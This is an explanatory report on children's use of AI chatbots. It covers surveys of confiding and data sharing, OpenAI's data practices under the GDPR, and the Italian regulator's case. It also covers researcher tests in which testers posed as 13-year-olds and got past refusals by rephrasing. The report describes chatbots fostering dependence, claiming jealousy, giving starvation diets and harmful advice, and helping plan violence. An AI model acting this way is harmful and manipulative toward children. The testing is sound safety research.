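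Common Sense Media's 2026 American survey (cited by the Australian regulator as O'Neil et al., 2026) found that 45% of AI users who felt lonely at least some of the time had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who rarely or never felt lonely. The share was 48% among those who found it hard to make friends and 31% among those who didn't.

Common Sense Media acknowledges that a single survey can't show whether loneliness leads children to chatbots or chatbots make them lonelier. In Britain, Internet Matters found a similar difference in how children experience the conversations. Among vulnerable children who had used a chatbot, 50% said it felt like talking to a friend, compared with 35% of all child users.

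### In place of people or alongside them

The main worry about confiding is that children will take problems to a chatbot that they would otherwise have taken to a person. In Robb and Mann's survey, 33% of the teenagers who had used AI as a companion had chosen to discuss something important or serious with it instead of with a real person. They made up about 24% of all the teenagers surveyed. Half of them had done this only once or twice, and 4% of companion users did it frequently.

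In the 2026 survey, Common Sense Media asked children whom they would talk to first about their feelings or personal problems. Most (56%) chose a trusted adult, 32% chose a friend, and just 5% chose a chatbot. Yet 37% of AI users, or about 32% of all the children, had discussed these topics with AI. Most of the children who had done so therefore seem to use chatbots in addition to talking to people.

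Children who are struggling are more likely to say they would turn to a chatbot first. Among those who often felt lonely, 14% said they would, as did 16% of those who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, compared with 2% of the happiest children. These answers describe what children think they would do, which may differ from what they actually do.

RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. That was up from 13.1% a year earlier and about the same as the share who had received professional counselling (19.8%). KPRC Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026) reports that most of these users said the advice was helpful.

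Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field* (2026) discusses this in the context of strained mental health services and gaps in care. A chatbot is available immediately, and a child who is too embarrassed to ask an adult may still ask a machine. But some young people evidently use chatbots alongside professional care. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026) reports that, in the same RAND study, those who had spoken with a physician about their mental health in the previous six months had 1.89 times the odds of using a chatbot for such advice. The 95% confidence interval is 1.18 to 3.03, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

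Chatbots may also help teenagers practise social skills. Robb and Mann report that 39% of companion users had applied skills in real life that they had practised with AI, such as starting conversations or expressing emotions. Almost all the rest (60%) said they didn't practise social skills with AI, and the published answer options didn't include having practised a skill but never used it. The result therefore shows that some teenagers believe the practice carried over, but not how often it fails to.

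The users also judged for themselves whether the advice was helpful, and they can find an agreeable reply as helpful as a sound one. A parent or friend might notice the difference, but nearly two-thirds of the young people who had sought mental health advice from chatbots had told no one. In eSafety's announcement of its survey, Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, said that AI "is not a trusted adult" and cannot replace human support.

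A chatbot can at least point a child towards such support. Of the American children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% said a chatbot had told them where to get mental health help, according to Common Sense Media. Many of the others may have raised ordinary problems that didn't need a referral. But even among the children who felt lonely and had talked to AI about their feelings, only 48% had received this information.

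## The personal information children give to chatbots

A child who confides in a chatbot is also giving information to the company that runs it. The eSafety Commissioner asked Australian children which items on a list they had ever told a chatbot or uploaded to one. Of the children who had used a chatbot, 37% had shared something the regulator classes as personal, private or sensitive.

| Information shared | Share of child users |
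|---|---|
| Photos of themselves or friends | 20% |
| Things they hadn't told anyone else, "like secrets" | 12% |
| Birthday | 12% |
| School, college or workplace | 11% |
| Full name | 11% |
| Address | 5% |

The regulator also gives a lower total of 32%, which excludes children's names and birthdays and their parents' names because a service may have required them for registration or an age check. Although 12% had given their birthday and 11% their full name, this total is only 5 points below the 37%, because most of these children had also shared something else on the list. The 32% is the better measure of what children volunteer, but it may be slightly too low because it also excludes names and birthdays that came up in conversation. As shares of all the children surveyed, the two totals are about 25% and 29%.

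Neither total includes information mainly of commercial interest. For instance, 28% of users had told a chatbot about things they would like to buy or own.

Children aged 10 to 12 were about as likely as teenagers to share personal information, although ChatGPT, the chatbot most of them use, is not meant for anyone under 13.

The largest difference was by sexuality, with 57% of sexually diverse teenagers having shared something personal or sensitive, compared with 35% of straight teenagers. The sample included only 86 sexually diverse users, so the 22-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points. Part of the gap may come from the list of personal information, which included the teenager's sexuality. Sexually diverse teenagers were much more likely to have shared that (26% against 5%), perhaps because straight teenagers seldom see a reason to mention it. But sexually diverse teenagers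 were also nearly three times as likely to have shared secrets (29% against 10%), which the inclusion of sexuality in the list doesn't explain.

In the United States, Robb and Mann found that 24% of teenagers who had used AI companions had shared personal or private information with them, or about 17% of all teenagers surveyed. The Australian survey covered all chatbot use, including schoolwork, and its list of specific items probably reminded children of more than a general question would. The lower US figure therefore doesn't show that American teenagers are more careful.

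### What happens to a secret told to ChatGPT

Suppose a 15-year-old in Germany tells ChatGPT about panic attacks she has hidden from her parents. She uses a free account, gave her real age when she registered, and has linked it to her mother's account.

OpenAI keeps her message with her other chats until she deletes it. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated on 24 August 2026, its Irish subsidiary is legally responsible for her data, but the servers are outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). OpenAI relies on standard contract terms approved by the European Commission when it transfers data to countries whose data protection the EU has not recognised as adequate. It also collects technical data, such as her device type and approximate location.

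Whether the panic attacks can come up in a later chat depends on ChatGPT's memory. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, saved memories are on by default for linked teenagers where the feature is available, but "may be off in some regions". BGR, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that memory was off by default in the EU. OpenAI's current wording is consistent with that report but doesn't confirm it. Even with memory off, in rare, high-risk situations ChatGPT's safety features may draw on limited context from earlier chats.

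OpenAI may also use the conversation to train its models. This is the default on personal accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, and for linked teenagers, according to its parental controls page. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in the data before training, but doesn't promise to remove all of it.

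A teenager whose ChatGPT account isn't linked to a parent's can opt out of having her conversations used for training. Once the accounts are linked, only the parent can change this setting, so the teenager has to ask the parent or unlink the accounts, and OpenAI notifies the parent if she unlinks them. She can also use temporary chats, which OpenAI doesn't use for training. Opting out applies only to new conversations, and OpenAI may still train on a whole conversation if the user rates a reply in it with a thumbs up or down.

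OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would bring ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries the following week (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026)), but OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* excludes accounts that the company has identified as belonging to minors. The company identifies these accounts using the age on the account and, where available, a system that estimates age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists the general topics a person discusses among that system's signals, so children's conversations help determine whether they see ads.

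A classmate who registered as an adult, and whom the system didn't identify as a minor, could see ads. The initial European launch didn't include personalised ads, which can draw on past chats, but an ordinary ad can still reflect the subject of the current chat. OpenAI doesn't give chats to advertisers and rules out ads near conversations about health or mental health. The classmate might therefore get an ad for shoes after asking about running, but shouldn't get one for a therapy app after describing a panic attack. Anyone using ChatGPT without logging in can also see ads, but only ones OpenAI considers suitable for all ages.

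Other people may read the girl's message. A limited number of authorised OpenAI staff can access users' content, and the company may send portions of it to contractors for safety work and data labelling. Trained reviewers also look at serious concerns about self-harm or disordered eating before OpenAI alerts a linked parent. Panic attacks alone are not a listed reason for an alert. If the girl also wrote about hurting herself, her mother might receive a short description of the concern, but she couldn't read the conversation through the parental controls.

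If she deletes the chat, OpenAI promises to remove it within 30 days unless it has legal or security reasons to keep it longer. The promise doesn't cover material that OpenAI has already separated from her account and stripped of identifying details for training. She has to delete saved memories separately, so ChatGPT may still refer to the panic attacks after the chat is gone.

These are OpenAI's own descriptions of its practices. Users cannot check some of them, such as how thoroughly the company removes personal details before training.

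### What EU data protection law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for each use of personal data. Consent is one such basis, and Article 8 sets the age at which children can give it to an online service by themselves. The default is 16, but countries can set it as low as 13. Sweden chose 13, Italy 14 and France 15, while Germany and Ireland kept 16. Below that age, a parent must consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check that the parent has done so.

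This rule has little effect on ChatGPT because it applies only where a company relies on consent, and OpenAI mostly relies on other legal bases. It treats answering a user's messages as part of its contract with the user, and training on them as a "legitimate interest", which requires no consent but gives people a right to object. It asks for consent to personalise ads, but doesn't show ads to users it knows to be minors. The German girl is too young to consent to data processing herself in her country, but Article 8 would not require her mother's agreement for either the reply or the training. OpenAI requires parental permission for all users under 18, but that is its own condition.

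A company that relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for processing personal data must weigh them against the interests of the people affected, and the GDPR gives particular weight to those of children. If the company relies on a contract instead, national law determines whether a 15-year-old can make a binding one.

Article 9 of the GDPR gives sensitive information stronger protection. It prohibits the use of data about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation, among other subjects, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Explicit consent is on that list, but a contract and legitimate interests are not. OpenAI's European privacy policy sets out its legal bases in a table of purposes, with no separate entry for health data. A girl who describes her panic attacks to ChatGPT wants a reply, but it is doubtful that this amounts to explicit consent, and it does not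 mean she agrees to the use of her data for training.

### The Italian case

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, was the first to act against OpenAI over these issues. Its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the investigation, traces the case to a bug on 20 March 2023 that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats in place of their own. OpenAI confirmed that names, email addresses and some payment card details might also have been visible to strangers.

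Ten days later the authority temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, partly because ChatGPT had no age filter. OpenAI intended the service for people over 13, but without a filter, younger children could receive replies unsuited to their development. OpenAI suspended access in Italy. In April the authority lifted the ban, subject to several conditions, including an age gate and a plan to keep out children under 13, as well as older minors without parental consent.

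OpenAI's age gate relied on users to answer truthfully. New users entered a date of birth, and those aged 13 to 17 confirmed that a parent had agreed. In September 2023 the company told the authority that it would have an outside firm, Yoti, check ages using identity documents or selfies.

Italy's data protection authority concluded in November 2024 that OpenAI had broken the GDPR. It found that the company had not reported a data breach to it, had not identified a legal basis for training before training began, had given people too little information and had no system to verify age. It also found that OpenAI had not carried out an information campaign ordered in 2023. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media.

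On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled the decision because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in the EU deals mainly with the data protection authority of that country. OpenAI had no such establishment when ChatGPT launched, so every national authority could act. But on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Italian authority opened formal proceedings, Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, but the court held that the authority should have handed over any case it had not yet decided.

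The court examined only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*. The court therefore made no finding on whether OpenAI had needed better age checks or had a legal basis for training. A commentator for the Cross-Border Data Forum had questioned the size of the fine but thought the authority's findings, including the lack of age verification at launch, were "difficult to contest on the merits".

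The Irish commission, which is separate from the Irish regulator that helps to supervise ChatGPT under the DSA, is now responsible for the questions. The court did not set a deadline. PPC Land notes that critics have long accused the commission of being slow, and that the EU's General Court ruled in January 2025 that the commission had wrongly refused to investigate a 2018 complaint about Meta.

### Documented and feared harms

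A 2023 bug caused ChatGPT to expose private information. A chat's title alone can reveal a secret, especially next to a name. The Italian decision's account of the bug doesn't show how many of those affected were minors, and OpenAI could hardly have known, since it wasn't checking ages at the time.

Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start, PPC Land reports. This breach of the law concerns users in general and how OpenAI obtained their data, and the finding doesn't establish whether anyone was harmed as a result.

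The surveys can't fill this gap. The eSafety Commissioner asked what children had shared, not whether anyone had misused it. The regulator worries that children don't understand how companies store and reuse what they disclose, and cites Bernardo's 2025 report for the European Data Protection Supervisor, which suggests that emotionally engaging chatbots may make users less cautious. Both concerns are plausible, but the survey didn't test either.

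Advertising is another concern. In January 2026 the US senator Ed Markey warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and six other technology executives that ads in chatbots could exploit users' emotional connection to them, according to Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026). The risk to minors on ChatGPT depends mainly on how many of them OpenAI mistakes for adults.

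The danger from strangers is also easy to overstate. A photo, a school and an address would be enough to find a child, but a chat, unlike a public post, doesn't normally reach strangers unless there is a breach or someone shares it. For a teenager who has told ChatGPT something their family doesn't know, such as being gay, a more immediate risk may be a relative who picks up an unlocked phone. OpenAI's parental controls don't reveal chats, but the history stays in the app until the teenager deletes it. Users can lock individual chats to hide them from the sidebar and search, but not every account has this feature.

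## Harmful exchanges between chatbots and children

A chatbot's reply can itself harm a child, regardless of how the company handles the child's information. Evidence comes from surveys of children about what chatbots have said to them, and from tests in which researchers pose as children and count the bad answers. The two methods produce very different figures.

The eSafety Commissioner gave Australian children who had used a chatbot a list of behaviours and asked whether a chatbot had ever done any of them. Of these children, 20% chose at least one. The regulator calls these behaviours "potentially inappropriate or harmful interactions", and they range from bossiness to pornography.

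### What makes up the 20%

| Category | Share of child users | What children said a chatbot had done |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 13% | Tried to keep them talking (8%); suggested that only it really understood them (5%); suggested they wouldn't be okay without it (4%); tried to boss them around (4%); said it was jealous of their time with friends or family (3%) |
| Hateful remarks about groups | 9% | Said mean, offensive or unfair things about girls or women (5%); about boys or men, a culture or country, people with a disability, or a religion (4% each); about transgender or gender-diverse people (3%); about gay, lesbian or bisexual people (3% of teenagers) |
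| Harmful advice | 6% | Suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body (4%), or that might upset or hurt someone else (4%) |
| Personal bullying | 6% | Said mean things or called them names (4%); said something offensive about their identity (3%) |
| Sexual content or nude images | 7% of teenagers | Shared a nude image or video (4%); chatted about kissing or sex (4%); shared a sexual image or video (3%) |

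Three percent said a chatbot had asked them to do something that made them feel uncomfortable or unsafe. The regulator asked only teenagers about sexual chat and sexual images, but it asked children of all ages about nude images, and 4% of them had received one.

The categories overlap heavily. Even without sexual content, the shares add up to 34%, so the 20% of children who reported any harmful behaviour had met at least 1.7 kinds each on average. The remarks about groups overlap even more, since the 9% who reported any chose about three groups each. A few chatbots may make offensive remarks about every group, or some children may have ticked boxes indiscriminately.

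The most common item, reported by 8% of children, was a chatbot that tried to keep them talking, and it is also among the hardest to interpret. The regulator describes this in its text as happening when the child wanted to stop, but the chart label is only "Tried to make you keep talking with it", which could describe the routine question at the end of many chatbot replies ("Would you like me to make a plan?"). These questions are so common that if every child had counted them, far more than 8% would have ticked the item. Most of the 8% therefore probably had something more insistent in mind. Without this item, the overall figure would be between 12% and 20%, depending on how many of these children also reported something else.

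An earlier warning from the same regulator, eSafety's *New safety advisory warns unrestricted chatbots threaten child development*, described AI companions as "often designed to encourage ongoing interaction". The survey shows that children notice such behaviour, but it does not show whether companies intended it.

### What the figure leaves open

The regulator asked whether each kind of exchange had ever happened, so a child who received one rude reply two years ago counts the same as one whom a chatbot insults every evening. It also asked how chatbots had made children feel, but it did not link those feelings to particular exchanges. The results therefore don't show how severe the exchanges were.

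The survey also didn't ask which product was responsible. Jealousy and claims of special understanding sound like a companion playing a character, but at least about half of the affected children had used only assistants. About 308 children had had a potentially harmful interaction (20% of 1,539), and only about 156 had ever used a companion (8% of 1,950). Even if all 156 were among the 308, that leaves about 152 who had used only assistants. ChatGPT is by far the most popular assistant, but the survey can't show how many of these children were using it.

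Some children may have asked for the content they reported. The regulator acknowledges that it doesn't know whether nude images and sexual chats were unsolicited, and calls exploring sexuality a normal part of growing up. It is also unclear whether hateful remarks were unsolicited. A pupil who asks a chatbot for examples of wartime propaganda will see offensive statements about a group of people, and might well report them.

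Exposure was similar at every age, and among children with and without a disability, even though those with a disability bring more personal matters to chatbots. The regulator counts diagnosed mental health conditions as disabilities. The clear exception was sexually diverse teenagers, 31% of whom had been exposed, compared with 16% of straight teenagers. Most of that gap comes from controlling behaviour, which 23% of sexually diverse teenagers and 11% of straight teenagers had encountered. Sexually diverse teenagers' greater use of AI companions may explain part of the difference, but the sample included too few of these teenagers to test this.

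The survey ended before Australia's rules for AI services took effect on 9 March 2026, so these figures are a baseline for judging the rules and do not measure their effect.

### Telling the company

Of the Australian children who used chatbots, 32% knew of a way to report upsetting content on at least one of the tools they had used. Another 16% believed that none of their tools had one, and 52% weren't sure. Awareness was higher among children who had had a potentially harmful interaction (50%, compared with 28% of the rest), perhaps because some of them had looked for a way to report it.

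These answers measure children's knowledge of the products rather than what the products contain. OpenAI, for instance, gives users in the EU a web form for reporting content. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, tested the form in September 2025 and described the result in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content*. Its researchers opened an account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations about self-harm and eating disorders with GPT-5, then the model behind ChatGPT. The next day they separately reported the 20 replies they considered most harmful.

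After two weeks they had received one answer, with no indication of which report it was about. OpenAI may have read the other 19 reports without replying, or treated 20 complaints from one account as a single case, but a child who had sent them couldn't have known what had happened.

### Sixty prompts, 1,200 replies

CCDH published its best-known test, *Fake Friend*, in August 2025. The researchers invented three American 13-year-olds: a girl with depression, a girl fixated on losing weight and a boy who wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. They opened a free ChatGPT account for each, gave the character's age as 13, and spent up to two hours putting 20 prepared prompts to GPT-4o, the model then in use. When ChatGPT refused, they gave an innocent-sounding reason and tried again.

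All three characters received replies that the researchers judged harmful. Two received their first within two minutes, and the third within 20 minutes. Of the 60 prompts, 45 produced such a reply, often along with warnings and helpful advice. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and reported in *New study sheds light on ChatGPT's alarming interactions with teens* (2025) that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity but then gave detailed, personalised plans.

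Most news reports repeated the figure of 53%, which comes from a second stage. CCDH sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's API, which lets software query a model directly. The researchers marked 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) as harmful, including 66% of those on eating disorders, 50% of those on drugs and alcohol, and 44% of those on suicide and self-harm. A reply counted as harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour, even if it contained a warning. A second researcher checked the coding, and a third helped settle disagreements.

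API requests do not come from an account with a registered age, so the 53% is not the rate for 13-year-olds. In the tests with accounts, which were closer to a child's experience, 45 of the 60 prompts produced harmful replies, compared with 36 that produced at least one over the API. CCDH suspects that hidden instructions in the ChatGPT app make the model more compliant. A simpler explanation is that the researchers argued with the model when it refused prompts in the app.

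The 1,200 replies also contain less information than their number suggests. Since only 36 prompts ever produced a harmful reply over the API, all 638 harmful replies must have come from the 720 that those prompts received:

638 ÷ (36 × 20) = 89%

Of the 60 prompts, 24 produced no harmful responses in 20 attempts each, while GPT-4o failed on the others nearly every time. This makes the failures easy to reproduce, but it also means that CCDH effectively tested 60 questions rather than 1,200, so the result depends heavily on which questions it chose. Even if CCDH had drawn them at random from what children really ask, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points.

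The researchers wrote the prompts to reflect the interests of vulnerable teenagers, partly using online forums about self-harm, rather than drawing them at random. The prompts vary greatly in how alarming they are, from a question about what "legal highs" are, which a school drugs lesson would also cover, to requests for diets that would endanger any child. It is debatable whether answering the milder prompts counts as harmful, but a chatbot that writes a starvation diet for a user registered as 13 has failed by any standard, including OpenAI's own published rules for its models.

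### Was GPT-5 worse?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the day after CCDH's report came out. OpenAI had trained earlier models to either answer or refuse risky questions. It trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", responses that help as much as possible within safety limits. OpenAI reports that this improved both safety and helpfulness compared with training on refusals.

CCDH disagreed, and in October it published a comparison in which GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 63 of 120 prompts (53%) and GPT-4o to 52 (43%), according to Futurism. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) reported that CCDH called on EU regulators to intervene under the AI Act and the DSA.

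The comparison is weaker than it looks. If the replies are treated as independent, the gap of 9 points has a margin of error of almost 13, so chance could explain it. Matching the two models' replies prompt by prompt might give a firmer answer, but the totals alone don't allow it. The results for GPT-4o are a further reason for caution, because CCDH had scored it at 53% in August and now scored it at 43%. Notes published by the EU's online safety platform for children, Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026), describe the questions as the same. If so, repeating the test on one model moved the result by as much as changing models did. (The slides for that meeting, by CCDH's head of public affairs, Kaun (2026), add to the confusion by giving 43% as the result of *Fake Friend*.)

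CCDH found a much larger difference in how often the replies ended by inviting the user to continue, which GPT-5 did 99% of the time and GPT-4o 9%. The gap is too large to be due to chance. GPT-4o's 9% is odd, though, because in the August test it had made such suggestions in 297 of its 638 harmful replies, and those alone are about a quarter of all 1,200 replies. The rise was probably real but smaller than 90 percentage points.

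OpenAI objected that CCDH had used the API instead of ChatGPT, and that the test predated safety updates in early October, Futurism reported. The first objection has some merit, since a company can add protections in the app that the API lacks. But CCDH's test from Dublin used the ordinary app, with GPT-5 and an account registered to a 13-year-old, and still produced at least 20 replies the researchers considered harmful.

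The objection about timing is stronger. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the 3 October update, which reduced replies that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. OpenAI measured this reduction itself, against its own standards, and many failures could remain if there were many to begin with.

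### Ten chatbots and the same violent scenarios

In December 2025 CCDH and the broadcaster CNN posed as 13-year-old boys to test ten chatbots. In their 18 scenarios, half set in the United States and half in Ireland, a user showed signs of distress and then moved towards planning an attack. According to MobileSyrup, the scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and bombings, and the questions grew more specific during the conversation.

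The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reported in March 2026, when CCDH published the results, that the chatbots on average enabled violence in three-quarters of the tests and discouraged it in 12%. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their replies, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Perplexity helped in every reply and Meta AI in 97%. Only Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more often than they helped, and only Claude consistently tried to dissuade the user from violence, doing so in 76% of its replies.

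CCDH gave all ten chatbots the same scenarios, so the scenarios, even if they were extreme, can't explain why Claude and Perplexity behaved so differently. Safer replies were evidently possible with the technology of the time, but few children benefit from them. Claude's terms restrict it to adults, and only 3% of the Australian children had used it, compared with 14% for Meta AI.

In a news report carried by LexisNexis, a Google spokesperson replied that the tests used "an older model that no longer powers Gemini". Google's internal review of its current model found that it responded appropriately to the vast majority of the prompts and gave no usable information beyond what a library or the open web contains. Anthropic and OpenAI told CCDH that they were constantly improving their safety features, according to Better Internet for Kids.

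CCDH has a stake in the outcome of its research. At the same meeting in May 2026, it recommended that the Commission designate large standalone chatbots as search engines under the DSA. The Commission did so with ChatGPT three months later. CCDH's prompts, counts and scoring rules for *Fake Friend* are public, so others can check that work.

### What happens in longer conversations

In *Testimony of Robbie Torney*, Torney (2025) told a US Senate committee that Common Sense Media had tested leading chatbots using accounts modelled on teenagers. The tests covered subjects including self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content and mental health crises. In October 2025 the organisation rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers, but credited it with "meaningful progress".

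Common Sense Media published its most detailed assessment of general chatbots, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), in November. Its researchers and psychiatrists at Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab examined ChatGPT with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI with Llama 4. The work took four months, according to Klein's *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025). The testers used teenagers' accounts with the available protections switched on, except on Claude, which has no version for minors.

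The testers based the scenarios on the psychiatrists' experience with patients and covered 13 conditions, from anxiety to psychosis. Some tests consisted of one explicit message and one reply. In others, the symptoms came out gradually over many messages, as they might with a real teenager. The testers then judged whether each chatbot recognised that the person could be in danger and whether it took reasonable steps to prevent harm.

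The chatbots mostly did well on the short tests. Common Sense Media found that their replies to explicit statements about suicide and self-harm had improved significantly. In longer conversations they missed warning signs, strayed into side issues and offered general advice when they should have urged the teenager to get help. All four received the worst rating, "Unacceptable".

This is consistent with both CCDH's findings and OpenAI's defence. The version of ChatGPT that Common Sense Media assessed followed OpenAI's rules of 27 October, so it came after the update that OpenAI says made the model safer. The testers saw improvement in how it handled explicit messages about suicide. But the update evidently didn't solve the problem of long conversations, which matters because most Australian children who had discussed personal things with ChatGPT began doing so only after using it several times.

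Unlike CCDH's tests, the assessment gives neither the number of conversations nor a failure rate in its description of the method, so its verdict of "Unacceptable" rests on expert judgement and examples. Readers can't use it to work out how often a chatbot misses a crisis or whether a later version misses fewer. Common Sense Media's newer study, *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), reports a count of more than 3,100 exchanges, but it covers five therapy apps instead of general chatbots.

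### Results that newer models have overtaken

Almost all the percentages in these tests come from models that their makers have since replaced. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o the day after *Fake Friend* appeared. OpenAI then changed GPT-5 in October 2025, and the tests on violence that December used GPT-5.1. By August 2026, OpenAI was comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant, which it called a previous production model for ChatGPT. None of the CCDH or Common Sense Media tests described here covers either model. CCDH said in May that it would also test ChatGPT 6.

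The old figures therefore don't show how often ChatGPT gives harmful replies today. The current models may still be unsafe, and the comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5 gives no reason to assume that each new model improves on the last. OpenAI's own benchmarks can't bring the figures up to date either. The company warns that scores from different system cards (its safety reports on each model) are generally not directly comparable, because it changes the test questions, grading and policies over time.

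Some findings should stay relevant longer than the percentages. Chatbots failed long tests after passing short ones, and chatbots from different companies answered the same questions very differently. Tests of a new model would be more useful if they included long conversations and competing chatbots.

### Why 4% and 53% can both be right

In the Australian survey, 4% of child users said a chatbot had suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body. In CCDH's test, 53% of replies to selected questions were harmful. These figures don't conflict, because the survey counted children and the test counted replies.

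The connection between them is easiest to see for a single conversation. The chance that a child's conversation with a chatbot goes wrong in this way is roughly

chance that the child asks a dangerous question × chance that the reply is harmful

A test like CCDH's estimates how often a chatbot responds harmfully to risky questions, but not how often children ask them. At a failure rate of 53%, if one conversation in 100 contained such a question, about one in 190 would include a harmful answer. If one in 10,000 did, the figure would be about one in 19,000. How often children ask also varies widely, since most rarely or never do and a few may ask every night. For those few, the failure rate is a much better guide to risk than an average across all children.

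The survey covers both factors at once, but only includes what children notice and remember. A girl who wanted a starvation diet and got one may consider the reply helpful and not tick "harmful advice". A boy whose symptoms a chatbot overlooked may not realise that it missed anything. A survey of children would pick up almost none of these oversights, which Common Sense Media calls "missed breadcrumbs", so the 6% figure for harmful advice could be too low even if every child answered honestly.

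Tests also miss some harmful behaviour. CCDH counted follow-up suggestions, but none of its tests measured whether a chatbot claims to be jealous or tells a child that nobody else understands them. Controlling behaviour, the largest category in the Australian survey, may take weeks of conversation to develop, so a researcher with a list of 20 prompts and two hours is unlikely to see it.

Regulators can also question the companies directly. Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent formal transparency notices to the providers of four of the AI companions most popular there. Their answers revealed, as no survey of children could have, that three of the companions did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in a message.

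## What is known about effects on children's wellbeing

Counts of harmful replies show what children are exposed to, but not whether they end up worse off. Researchers don't yet know whether chatbots improve or damage children's mental health overall. Most studies are one-off surveys, and few have followed minors over time. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, found no research that had tracked young people to see whether chatbots changed their risk of suicide.

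### How children say chatbots make them feel

The eSafety Commissioner asked Australian children who had used a chatbot how often it had made them feel various emotions. 85% said it had made them feel a positive emotion at least some of the time, and 47% said the same of a negative emotion.

| Positive feeling | Share of child users | Negative feeling | Share of child users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed or knowledgeable | 75% | Confused | 36% |
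| Reassured or proved right | 62% | Annoyed, frustrated or angry | 26% |
| Smart or clever | 59% | Worried or anxious | 20% |
| Happy or excited | 58% | Embarrassed or ashamed | 15% |
| Liked, valued or accepted | 45% | Hopeless | 15% |
| Attractive | 25% | Sad, upset or hurt | 14% |
| | | Unsafe or uncomfortable | 14% |

The most common negative feelings, confusion and annoyance, are also the mildest. A muddled explanation can confuse a child, and a wrong answer can annoy one, without any lasting effect on their wellbeing. Hopelessness is more worrying, and 15% of users, or about 12% of all the children surveyed, had felt it. But some of them may already have felt hopeless before the conversation, for example if they were telling ChatGPT about a dying grandparent.

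These feelings don't closely match the harmful exchanges that children reported. Sexually diverse teenagers were about twice as likely as straight teenagers to have had such an exchange, yet the regulator found broadly similar emotions in both groups. The sample included only 86 sexually diverse users, so the regulator could have missed a moderate difference. Children with a disability were no more likely than others to have had a harmful exchange, but more of them had felt something negative (54% against 45%). More of them had also felt liked, valued or accepted (51% against 44%), so chatbots may affect them more strongly, both positively and negatively.

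Of the 717 children who had felt something negative, 63% had told a real person about it at least some of the time, and 46% had told the chatbot. Only 6% always told a person. Teenagers were less likely than children aged 10 to 12 to have told a real person (59% against 73%), so parents are likely to hear less as their children get older.

### Why a single survey can't establish cause

Lonely children and those with mental health conditions confide in chatbots more than other children do. This pattern could arise whether chatbots harm children, help them or make no difference.

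Suppose that 200 of 1,000 children are struggling. Of these, 40% confide in a chatbot, compared with 20% of the other 800, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone. The share of struggling children in each group would be:

Children who confide: 80 ÷ (80 + 160) = 33%

Children who don't: 120 ÷ (120 + 640) = 16%

A survey would find that children who confide in a chatbot are twice as likely to be struggling, even though the chatbot had no effect. If the chatbot instead helped 20 of the 80 struggling children who confide in it to recover, the share of confiding children who are struggling would fall to 25%. That is still well above the 16% among other children, and a careless reader would conclude that chatbots are harmful.

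Struggling children probably seek out chatbots. *I am here for you* (2025) reports that chatbots with a relational style appeal especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. In *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, adolescents who had experienced emotional abuse were more anxious and more dependent on AI. Chatbots are unlikely to have caused the abuse, so the children's circumstances probably affect their use of AI rather than the other way around, though the study reports only an association.

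*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of young adults in which those who used AI for emotional support were more depressed and anxious, while those who used it for learning were less so. This is evidence that whether time with a chatbot is harmful also depends on what a person uses it for. The study doesn't show whether seeking emotional support from a chatbot makes people feel worse or whether people seek it because they already feel bad.

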